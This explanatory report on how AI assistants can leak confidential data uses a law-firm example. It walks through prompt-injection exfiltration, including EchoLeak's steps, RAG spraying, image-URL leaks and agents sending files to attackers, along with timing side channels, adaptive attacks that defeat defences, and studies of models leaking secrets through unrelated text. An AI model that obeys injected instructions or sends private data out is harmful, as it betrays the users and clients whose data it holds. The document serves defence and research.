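The best-known leak happened on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats. The fault did not involve the model. According to OpenAI, it may also have exposed the first message of a new chat and payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Those details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

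ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache and reached it through shared connections. Each connection returned answers in the order it received requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed on the connection and could go to the next request, which might be for a different user. A change to OpenAI's servers that morning caused a surge of cancellations. Most mismatched answers produced an error, but some looked valid because they had the expected format. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that the data belongs to the user who asked for it.

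Other leaks began with a feature that worked as designed. In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to a chat could tick a box that let search engines list it. *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 such chats through Google that July, some of them very personal. OpenAI removed the option within days, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. This was a product failure, because a user who wants to show one friend a conversation may not realise that ticking the box lets strangers find it through a search engine.

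Anthropic had a similar problem a year later. Novinky.cz's *Chatovali s AI robotem Claude a jejich konverzace byly veřejně dostupné* reported in July 2026 that search engines such as Google and Bing could find hundreds of Claude conversations that users had shared by link.

InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's website that could let an attacker copy a user's private chats if the user opened a shared link. The attacker could prepare a public chat containing a chart, which loaded a component that ran the attacker's code in the visitor's logged-in session. Security researchers, who had tested the flaw only on their own accounts, reported it on 18 October, and OpenAI fixed it by 26 October.

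A company that connects users to a model can also expose their conversations, however discreet the model is. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the AI platform 302.ai left open a storage area that held more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider found them.

### What timing and size reveal

Response times can leak information about other customers' prompts, even if the system never shows anyone the text. To save work, providers store the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. If customers share this cache, one of them can send a guess and time the reply. A quick start suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

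Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, timed replies from 17 providers and found that seven, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. With a shared cache, one customer can guess another's prompt and check whether the reply comes back faster, which suggests the prompt was already cached. The guess has to match from the first word, so the method works better on standard forms with one or two unknown entries than on free-form letters. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. A screened lawyer could still learn something about a colleague's work from a cache shared within one organisation.

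Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's reply but not its size or timing. Chatbots send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, so someone intercepting the traffic can see the length of each piece. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss et al., 2024) used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models, responded by adding random padding to each piece.

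In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that the size and timing of data could reveal a conversation's topic even when it was encrypted. They trained a program to recognise encrypted conversations about money laundering and tested it on 28 models. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, the program caught 5% to 20% of the target conversations for many of the models without flagging any unrelated ones. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral then added random text of varying length to their streamed replies. The researchers found that padding, sending words in batches and inserting dummy data each made the attack less accurate but did not stop it. An internet provider might therefore still learn that Arden's director has been asking about bankruptcy.

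### Separating people and matters

Thornton and colleagues argued that a model cannot disclose information that never reaches it. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes that software attach a list to each memory of the people present when the assistant recorded it. The memory may enter a later conversation only if everyone present in that conversation is on the list.

Suppose the partner and Arden's director discuss the shed where the drums of resin stood:

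| Who is in the conversation now | Can the assistant recall the shed? |
|---|---|
| The partner | Yes |
| The partner and the director | Yes |
| The partner, the director and Corbin's lawyer | No |
| Someone the software cannot identify | No |

A forbidden fact entered the context window in none of the 79 invented scenarios. Liu acknowledges that the rule guarantees this result, provided that the software knows who is present. The rule also blocks too much. If the partner told two colleagues the same thing in separate conversations, the assistant could not mention it when both colleagues were present.

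The rule isn't enough for a law firm. The partner was present when Birch's owner complained about the resin, so under the rule the assistant could recall the complaint while the partner is alone, drafting a letter for Arden. The firm also needs a separate memory for each matter, and software rather than the model should select which one is open. ChatGPT's project-only memory is a simple version of this. The letter also needs a check before it goes out, because Corbin's lawyer will read it without joining the conversation.

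Before the software searches for relevant passages, it should check what the user may open and which matter the work belongs to. Filtering the finished reply is too late, because forbidden passages may already have shaped it.

Labels have to follow information into whatever the assistant makes from it. Suppose a summary draws on two notes, one that the partner and Arden's director may see and another that the partner and Birch's owner may see. Only the partner may see the summary. If nobody recorded a summary's sources, it can't be labeled safely this way, so Liu's system shows it only to the assistant's owner.

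An assistant can also leak information by telling a user that it has withheld something. In a 2026 notice, Microsoft announced that Copilot would tell users when a policy had restricted some content. This helps an honest user understand why an answer is incomplete, but it may also confirm that a restricted file on the subject exists. In Liu's system, a direct lookup returns the same "not found" whether an entry is missing or forbidden. That is better for a screened lawyer, who may not be allowed to know that a file exists. Microsoft's message suits an office where everyone knows which files exist.

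To test whether Birch's information leaks into Arden's case, the firm can plant an invented fact in Birch's folder and work on Arden's case as usual. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses this method, hiding facts in ordinary-looking files such as a half-finished loan application. It then checks the agent's working record, the user's own memory store and other users' stores. The firm should check the same places, because the fact may have leaked without yet appearing in a reply.

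## Theft through instructions hidden in content

Most leaks through memory, search and shared links are accidents, but an outsider can also cause one deliberately by giving the assistant something to read. Someone who wants Arden's paint recipe could email the law firm what looks like a routine enquiry but contains instructions for any AI system that reads it to find the recipe and send it to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection: the assistant follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if a principal had given them. They call sending private data to an attacker exfiltration.

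### One stream of text

A mail program can display the words "delete every message" without deleting anything, because it keeps the text of an email separate from its own commands. A language model has no such separation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent's software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the result of every tool call into a single string, and feeds that string to the model at each step. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), writes that everything "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the fragments of text that models process. The string does mark which part came from whom, but the model only learned in training to give some parts more weight than others, and nothing forces it to do so.

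Users often want the assistant to act on instructions in an email, so telling the model to ignore them all would not solve the problem. If Corbin's lawyer writes "please confirm by Friday", the partner may well want the assistant to confirm. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user, and an attacker can write text to mislead it. Attackers commonly present the theft as a step that the user's task requires.

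### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data from an assistant that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The firm's assistant has all three, since it can search clients' files, read mail from strangers and send messages. Removing any one of them would keep the recipe from the thief, but the partner would lose something each time:

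| Removed | What the assistant can still do | What the partner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Summarise or translate an email that the partner pastes in | Answers that depend on the files, such as when the supervisor is free |
| Untrusted content | Search the firm's own notes and write to clients | Help with mail from Corbin's lawyer, new enquirers and other outsiders |
| A way out | Read everything and draft replies | Sending mail, booking meetings and searching the web automatically |

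A law firm can probably most easily give up the assistant's ability to send information outside the firm, because the partner should read a letter to the other side before it goes anyway. Hidden instructions could still do some damage, for example by making the assistant leave a deadline out of a summary. Untrusted content is harder to remove than it looks, because the firm's own folders hold papers from outsiders, such as Corbin's delivery records, and a colleague may forward a stranger's email.

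Some of the ways data can leak are also easy to overlook. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to display a link or an image, and either can carry data to someone else's server.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot give away data from those sources. The employee did not have to click on anything. The researchers, who work as Aim Labs, called the flaw EchoLeak and considered it the first "zero-click" vulnerability found in an AI product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In outline, the attack worked like this:

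1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch injected instructions, but the email evaded it, as Reddy and Gujral recount in *EchoLeak*.
2. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then searches for relevant passages. To make sure the search finds the email, the attacker can write a long one that covers many likely questions, or send several. Aim Labs calls this "RAG spraying", according to techwormom.pages.dev.
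3. The attacker's text and the employee's private files are now in the same context window. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and picks out the most sensitive data.
4. Copilot puts the data inside a web address in its reply. Whoever runs the server at that address receives the data when a browser requests it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, notes that a dozen other products had already had this weakness. Copilot was supposed to remove such links, but the researchers got around that protection too.
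5. A link normally needs a click, but a browser loads images automatically. The researchers used an image address and routed the request through a Microsoft service that Copilot's page trusted, so the data left without any action by the employee.

Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025 and applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers make the more general point that a stranger's email should have no influence over data the stranger isn't allowed to see. Patching one route by which data can leave does not remove that influence.

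### More ways out

Agents can act as well as reply, which gives attackers more ways to extract data. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, quotes the security firm PromptArmor's account of its 2025 demonstration attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page disguised as a technical guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. The agent collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, then opened a browser and sent them to a malicious site.

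In January 2026 PromptArmor published two more demonstrations. In one, a malicious email made the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, send the contents of other messages to an online form that the attacker controlled. In the other, a document with hidden instructions made Anthropic's Cowork agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Both products restricted where data could go, but Superhuman's approved addresses included a Google site where anyone can create a form, and Cowork's included Anthropic's service. EchoLeak had also sent data out through a trusted address. A list of approved addresses gives little protection if outsiders can collect data at one of them.

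### Defences that rely on a model or a user

Most published defences rely on the model, or a second model, to recognise an attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the original tests of most of these defences, attackers' success rates were near zero, but the designers had used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used programs that improved each attack based on how the defended system had responded to the previous one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

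Some of the twelve were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. These were among the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
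| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request, and flags tool calls that still occur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

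Detectors fail partly because a successful injection can look like a routine office notice. Text saying that staff must log a change before saving it is harmless in most emails, so a detector strict enough to stop it would also block a lot of ordinary mail. People were better than programs at finding such wordings. In a competition the researchers ran, more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

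These attackers had more computing power than a typical thief, and some could see the detector's confidence score, so the percentages don't predict how often a random malicious email would succeed. But a thief can often buy the same product and test attacks on it, so a defence that only works against unprepared attackers is a weak reason to trust an assistant with Arden's recipe. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also argues that a resourceful attacker who knows the defence will tailor the attack to it. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attacks.

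Asking the user to confirm each risky action helps because the user won't treat hidden text as a command, but it works only if the user looks carefully. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such questions, and that attackers can trick people too. The software also has to trigger the question. OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to ask when unsure, but a model that has accepted an attacker's instructions may not follow its training to do so. Companies are moving towards asking fewer questions. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its programming agent Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This mode lets Claude Code take most actions without asking the user.

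Ordinary code can check the output instead. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive program against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked every secret they had been given. Application code that checked each reply before delivering it was the only defence that worked, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

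That result applies better to some secrets than to others, because code can search a reply for a known password but can't easily search for every way of saying that Birch plans to change suppliers.

### Rates in recent system cards

Models have become harder to attack. Anthropic publishes attack success rates for some of its models in the system cards that accompany their release. The rates below come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6.

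| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| | Using a computer's screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Using a computer's screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
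| Claude Opus 5 | The same general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The tests differ, so only the two rates at 15 attempts are directly comparable. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while programming, but most attacks succeeded when it worked through a screen, so a firm needs the figure for the kind of assistant it uses.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in its system card. Anthropic also warned in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

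Stronger attackers succeed more often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. Even so, 13% of attacks against it succeeded when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 34% succeeded at the largest budget. Attackers did better when they kept a database of strategies that had worked on earlier examples. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

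### Why a low rate may still be too high

Small risks add up over many attempts, just as small leak rates do over many tasks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt but 63% of the time with a hundred, so anyone who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If one malicious email in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who sends one to each of 100,000 people whose assistants can read their mail will steal data from about 100 of them. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, and the other 99,900 people may never notice or report the attempt.

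The failures may also be concentrated in a few wordings. If one wording in 1,000 works nearly every time, an attacker who finds it can reuse it against every product built on the same model. Accidental oversharing is different because nobody is searching for the tasks that cause it.

Even a success rate of zero in the 129 browser scenarios leaves some doubt. If the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Real attackers choose the attacks that work, so the scenarios are not a random sample.

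### CaMeL

If a model can't reliably recognise an attack, other software can limit what the model can do after it has been fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content and extracts what the program needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program step by step, makes the tool calls.

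Suppose the partner asks the assistant to email the supervisor's free dates to Corbin's lawyer. The first model writes a program that looks up the lawyer's address in the firm's contacts, finds the right email from Arden, has the second model extract the dates, and sends them. The first model never reads the thief's email, so that email can't add a step that sends the recipe. At worst, if the search finds the thief's email by mistake, the second model might return the thief's text instead of the dates.

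The interpreter guards against this too. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks the firm's rules before every tool call. A rule could stop the program from sending anything taken from a stranger's email, or make it ask the partner first. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which services a program can use. A sandbox that permits email would let through a plausible-looking email containing secrets, whereas CaMeL allows or blocks each tool call based on its context and where its data came from.

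Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging jobs, while an undefended system completed 84%. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because some of its features make it hard to determine in advance how information will flow through a program. It recommends a simpler language designed for security. CaMeL also depends on someone writing sensible rules.

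### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that decides one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. For an email, the permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

Anything made from the data inherits its labels. A summary of a trusted email and an untrusted one is untrusted. Only people who could read both emails may read the summary, the same rule Liu applies to shared memories.

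The software can enforce two policies before a tool call. The first allows an action with consequences, such as sending mail, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. The second allows information to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The model plays no part in either check, so no wording in an email can bypass them.

On its own, the first policy would make an email assistant nearly useless, because everything the model did after reading a stranger's email would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the model. Suppose the partner asks for a chat message summarizing the three newest emails. One email is from Arden's director and contains the recipe, one is from Corbin's lawyer, and one is from the thief.

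| Step | What the planning model sees | Labels and checks |
|---|---|---|
| The partner makes the request | The request | Trusted |
| The mail tool fetches three emails | Placeholders, because the software stores the text elsewhere | The stored text is untrusted, and each email keeps its own list of readers |
| A second model without tools summarises the stored text | Another placeholder | The summary is untrusted, and only the partner may read it |
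| The planning model asks to send the summary to the partner | The request and the placeholders | Allowed, because trusted text determined the action and the recipient, and the partner may read the summary |

The thief's instructions reached only the second model, which can't send anything. They might still have made it write a blank or misleading summary.

Suppose the planning model opens the thief's email itself, obeys it, and asks to send the recipe to the thief. The software blocks the request under the first policy because the decision came from a conversation that now contains untrusted text. The second policy would also block it, because the thief is not a permitted reader of the director's email.

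Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from an email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to "yes" or "no". A one-word answer can't contain hidden instructions, so a firm can reasonably let the planner act on it, although the thief could still cause an unwanted meeting.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The injection counts leave out cases that AgentDojo's automatic scoring got wrong, including three for FIDES with policies. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

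| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES with policies completed 50%. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The results for CaMeL and FIDES are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different models and policies.

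Some of the lost tasks are ones the policies are meant to block. Several banking jobs tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as making a payment. The user wants the agent to follow the file's instructions, but the software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES was among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and five of CaMeL's designers also worked on that study. Cleverer wording should not help an attacker much against rules that software enforces, but wrong labels or missing rules would. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a real firm has to guess which fields an attacker will choose. They also treated replies to the user as harmless by default. EchoLeak took data out through such a reply, so a firm whose chat window loads images would need to check replies as strictly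 as outgoing mail.

### What labels cannot settle

The labels are too coarse for the partner's original letter. The supervisor's availability and her chemotherapy come from the same email, which only the director and the partner may read, so FIDES would refuse to send either detail to Corbin's lawyer. The partner would have to make an exception, and an exception for the whole email would also allow the diagnosis to be sent.

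The firm could make a narrower exception and let the second model pass on only a date, because FIDES can also label the form that data takes. A date field can hold "1 June" but not the reason for it. This works for facts with a fixed format, but not for a paragraph explaining Arden's position.

FIDES also controls only what the assistant sends, so it doesn't prevent people from inferring secrets from the assistant's other actions. If the assistant books a meeting with a bankruptcy lawyer whenever a client's private accounts look bad, someone who can see the calendar may guess what is in the accounts. Costa and colleagues exclude such inferences from their guarantee because preventing them would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the assistant has read something secret.

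## Secrets inferred from harmless output

An assistant can reveal a secret through its writing even when no sentence states it. If the law firm's assistant has read about Arden's doubts over Arden's own case, it might write a more conciliatory letter to Corbin's lawyer about dates than it otherwise would, because anything in the context window can affect which word the model writes next. This can happen without anyone attacking the assistant, and a partner checking the letter for confidential facts would find none.

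Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found in 13 models that irrelevant details in a prompt influence what the model writes, an effect they call semantic leakage. The title of their paper, *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, refers to an example in which a character who likes yellow ends up driving a school bus.

### Stories written with a secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether the same thing happens when the detail is secret. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to choose which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

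No story contained its secret word, but many gave it away. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an old stringed instrument and its bow. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Given a single story and up to 20 guesses, the reader named Opus's word in 14 of 30 trials.

Holtzman and West also tried a stronger instruction, telling the model to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the word. The table shows how often the reader chose the right story. The last column shows how often it would have been right if it had reversed every answer.

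| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | The same, with answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

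Under the stronger instruction, most models avoided the secret so strongly that the reader usually picked the wrong story. To hide "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour. Someone who knows about the instruction can look for the story that fits the word least. GPT-5.4 seemed the most discreet model under the milder instruction, but its secrets would be the easiest to infer this way.

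Sonnet's stories leaked information about its secret word in a different way. When told to hide the word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse whatever the word was, except when it was "lighthouse". Anyone who had read several of these stories could notice the exception.

The stronger instruction did help against readers with no idea what the secret was. Across the seven models, these readers named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the milder instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The stronger instruction therefore protects a secret much better from a stranger than from someone who already suspects a few possibilities. Corbin has a list of its own customers, so to guess which one had complained, it would only have to choose among a few names.

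### What affects the leak

Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a reply that hardly varies can't carry information about a secret. Some models did leak in jokes with several paragraphs of setup. Among the five models tested on short essays, only Llama 4 clearly leaked (71%), apparently through its choice of topic. A letter about dates leaves a model even fewer choices than an essay, so it should leak less than a story. A client newsletter or a persuasive letter leaves the model more choices.

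Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, but readers were right 84% of the time with the 70-billion version. Leakage also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of the system prompt better over a long text and vary their writing more. Size can't be the whole explanation, since readers did no better than chance with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under the milder instruction.

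Holtzman and West found that some models hid a secret better when told to focus on a decoy word. For Llama 4, the reader's accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, but the decoy became detectable 71% of the time. Opus and DeepSeek improved by 16 to 19 percentage points, while Sonnet did not benefit. The method would be impractical for a law firm because its letters would drift towards an irrelevant subject.

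These secrets were single words, and many were easy to picture. With 15 randomly chosen nouns instead, the rates for the four models that leaked most fell to between 60% and 70%. Real secrets, such as a client's plan to change suppliers, may affect the output less, or in ways that only someone who knows the business would recognise.

### Why a forbidden subject still has an effect

A model must process the word "knives" to follow the instruction "do not mention knives". In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found that a model mentioned a subject in 10% of its replies without any instruction, and in none when told not to mention it. But a simple program could still detect the subject from the model's internal activity, and the replies were slightly closer to it in meaning than replies written without the instruction. For instance,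 a model forbidden to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear struggled not to. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that forbidding a subject generally left weaker traces than asking for it, so they did not see the full human effect. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports a rebound after instructions not to mention something, which grew when a longer text followed the instruction.

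People also reveal secrets through remarks that seem harmless. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, speakers described objects to a partner who couldn't see everything they could. A speaker who says "the small triangle" reveals that there is also a larger one. Telling speakers to conceal an object their partner couldn't see made them refer to it more often.

### The predicate inference game

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of leak as a game. Let *c* be the model's context and φ a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no question about that context. φ(*c*) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if no. For the law firm, the question might be whether the context contains Birch's complaint.

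An observer sends ordinary requests *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, reads the replies *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ, and guesses a value *b*, either 0 or 1. The observer wins if *b* = φ(*c*).

To guess well, the observer needs to estimate *P*(*r* | *p*, *b*), the probability that the model gives reply *r* to request *p* when the true answer is *b*. Studying the same model with contexts whose answers are already known makes this possible. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, the best guess is the value of *b* that makes this product larger:

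*P*(*r*₁ | *p*₁, *b*) × *P*(*r*₂ | *p*₂, *b*) × … × *P*(*r*ₖ | *p*ₖ, *b*)

Weak clues can together reveal a secret. Suppose the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each reply is 1.2 times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. One such reply raises an observer's probability of yes from 50% to only 55%, but 20 independent ones raise it to 97% (1.2²⁰ is about 38). As with refusals, the observer learns nothing only if the secret doesn't affect how likely each reply is.

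### Numbers recovered from unrelated replies

Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then asked for harmless output, such as lists of random numbers, and trained a small model to work out the secret from the replies.

Researchers recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, which a guess would get right once in 10,000 times, they recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini. With eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of individual digits right for Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. They never did better than chance against GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more. All these figures are best cases, taken from the most revealing type of request and the most successful method for each model.

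*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a similar leak in small open models. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked for lists of random even numbers. They threw out every list that contained the PIN or a close variant. From about 20 of the remaining lists, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and 36 were among their top five guesses.

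Their method needs the model's weights to calculate how likely the model would be to write the same lists with each candidate PIN, so it can't be used on a model whose provider keeps the weights private. But it can find traces that a reader of the text would miss, so Holtzman and West's failure to detect leaks in small models does not prove that small models are safe. Bhardwaj and colleagues had much less success with two other small models, recovering one of six PINs from one and none of six from the other.

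### Leakage through avoidance

Fairoze and colleagues think that models leak secret numbers by avoiding them. A model that has to protect the number 42 may leave it out of lists where it would normally appear. The researchers call this suppression and measure it as 1 − *P*(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ, where *P*(secret) is the secret's share of the *N*-digit numbers the model writes. The score is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if the secret appears as often as chance would predict.

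If a model picks two-digit numbers evenly from 00 to 99 but always skips its secret, about 13 other numbers will also be missing by chance after 200 picks, so the gap reveals little. After 1,000 picks, the secret will almost certainly be the only number missing. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so an observer has to know what is normal for that model. A missing number also can't easily explain the four-digit results, because it would take a huge sample to notice one missing number in 10,000. The classifier was probably using broader distortions as well.

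Several results support the explanation. When the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the context, they could recover only the protected one. Models that suppressed their secrets more also tended to leak more, although this mostly reflects the gap between the leaky and resistant models. The order among the three leakiest was not clear.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. This table shows the share of digits recovered from two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%:

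| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Four sentences forbidding disclosure | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One line asking the model to keep the secret private | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| A personal file with a general note about confidentiality | 4% | 8% | 66% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, the most forceful instruction made the secret easiest to recover. Gemini avoided its secret almost completely under every wording, so the wording made little difference.

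This evidence is limited because each figure comes from only ten secrets and the researchers trained their classifier only on replies to the four-sentence instruction. An attacker who trained one on replies to the short instruction might do better than 5%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that wording had the opposite effect. They tested whether they could tell from a single list of numbers which of four PINs, if any, Qwen3-8B had been given. When they simply told the model not to reveal the PIN, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This fell to 60% when they told it not to let the PIN affect the numbers, and to 44% when they warned it of an audit for leaks. The results may differ partly because their stronger instructions concerned the PIN's influence, whereas the formal policy that Fairoze and colleagues used mostly listed forms of disclosure.

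The small model may also leak for another reason. It printed the PIN itself in about 2% of lists, at least ten times the rate expected from random even numbers. This suggests its output sometimes moved towards the secret, as the storytellers' did, instead of away from it. A stronger instruction can therefore reduce the leak in one model and increase it in another, and an operator can't know which without testing.

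### A test on user memories

Assistants hold facts about people more often than random numbers, so Fairoze and colleagues reused an invented person and writing tasks from CIMemories, the benchmark of stored user facts. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 15 of the person's memories, chosen at random, and tried to tell from its writing whether a particular memory was among them.

They compared a classifier trained on Opus's replies with a judge, another language model that read only the text and looked for places where the reply repeated the memory. The last column is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which would be 0 for guessing.

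| Method | Memories detected | False alarms | Advantage over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the text | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |
| Trained classifier, normal setting | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Trained classifier, strict setting | 14.0% | 2.4% | 0.116 |

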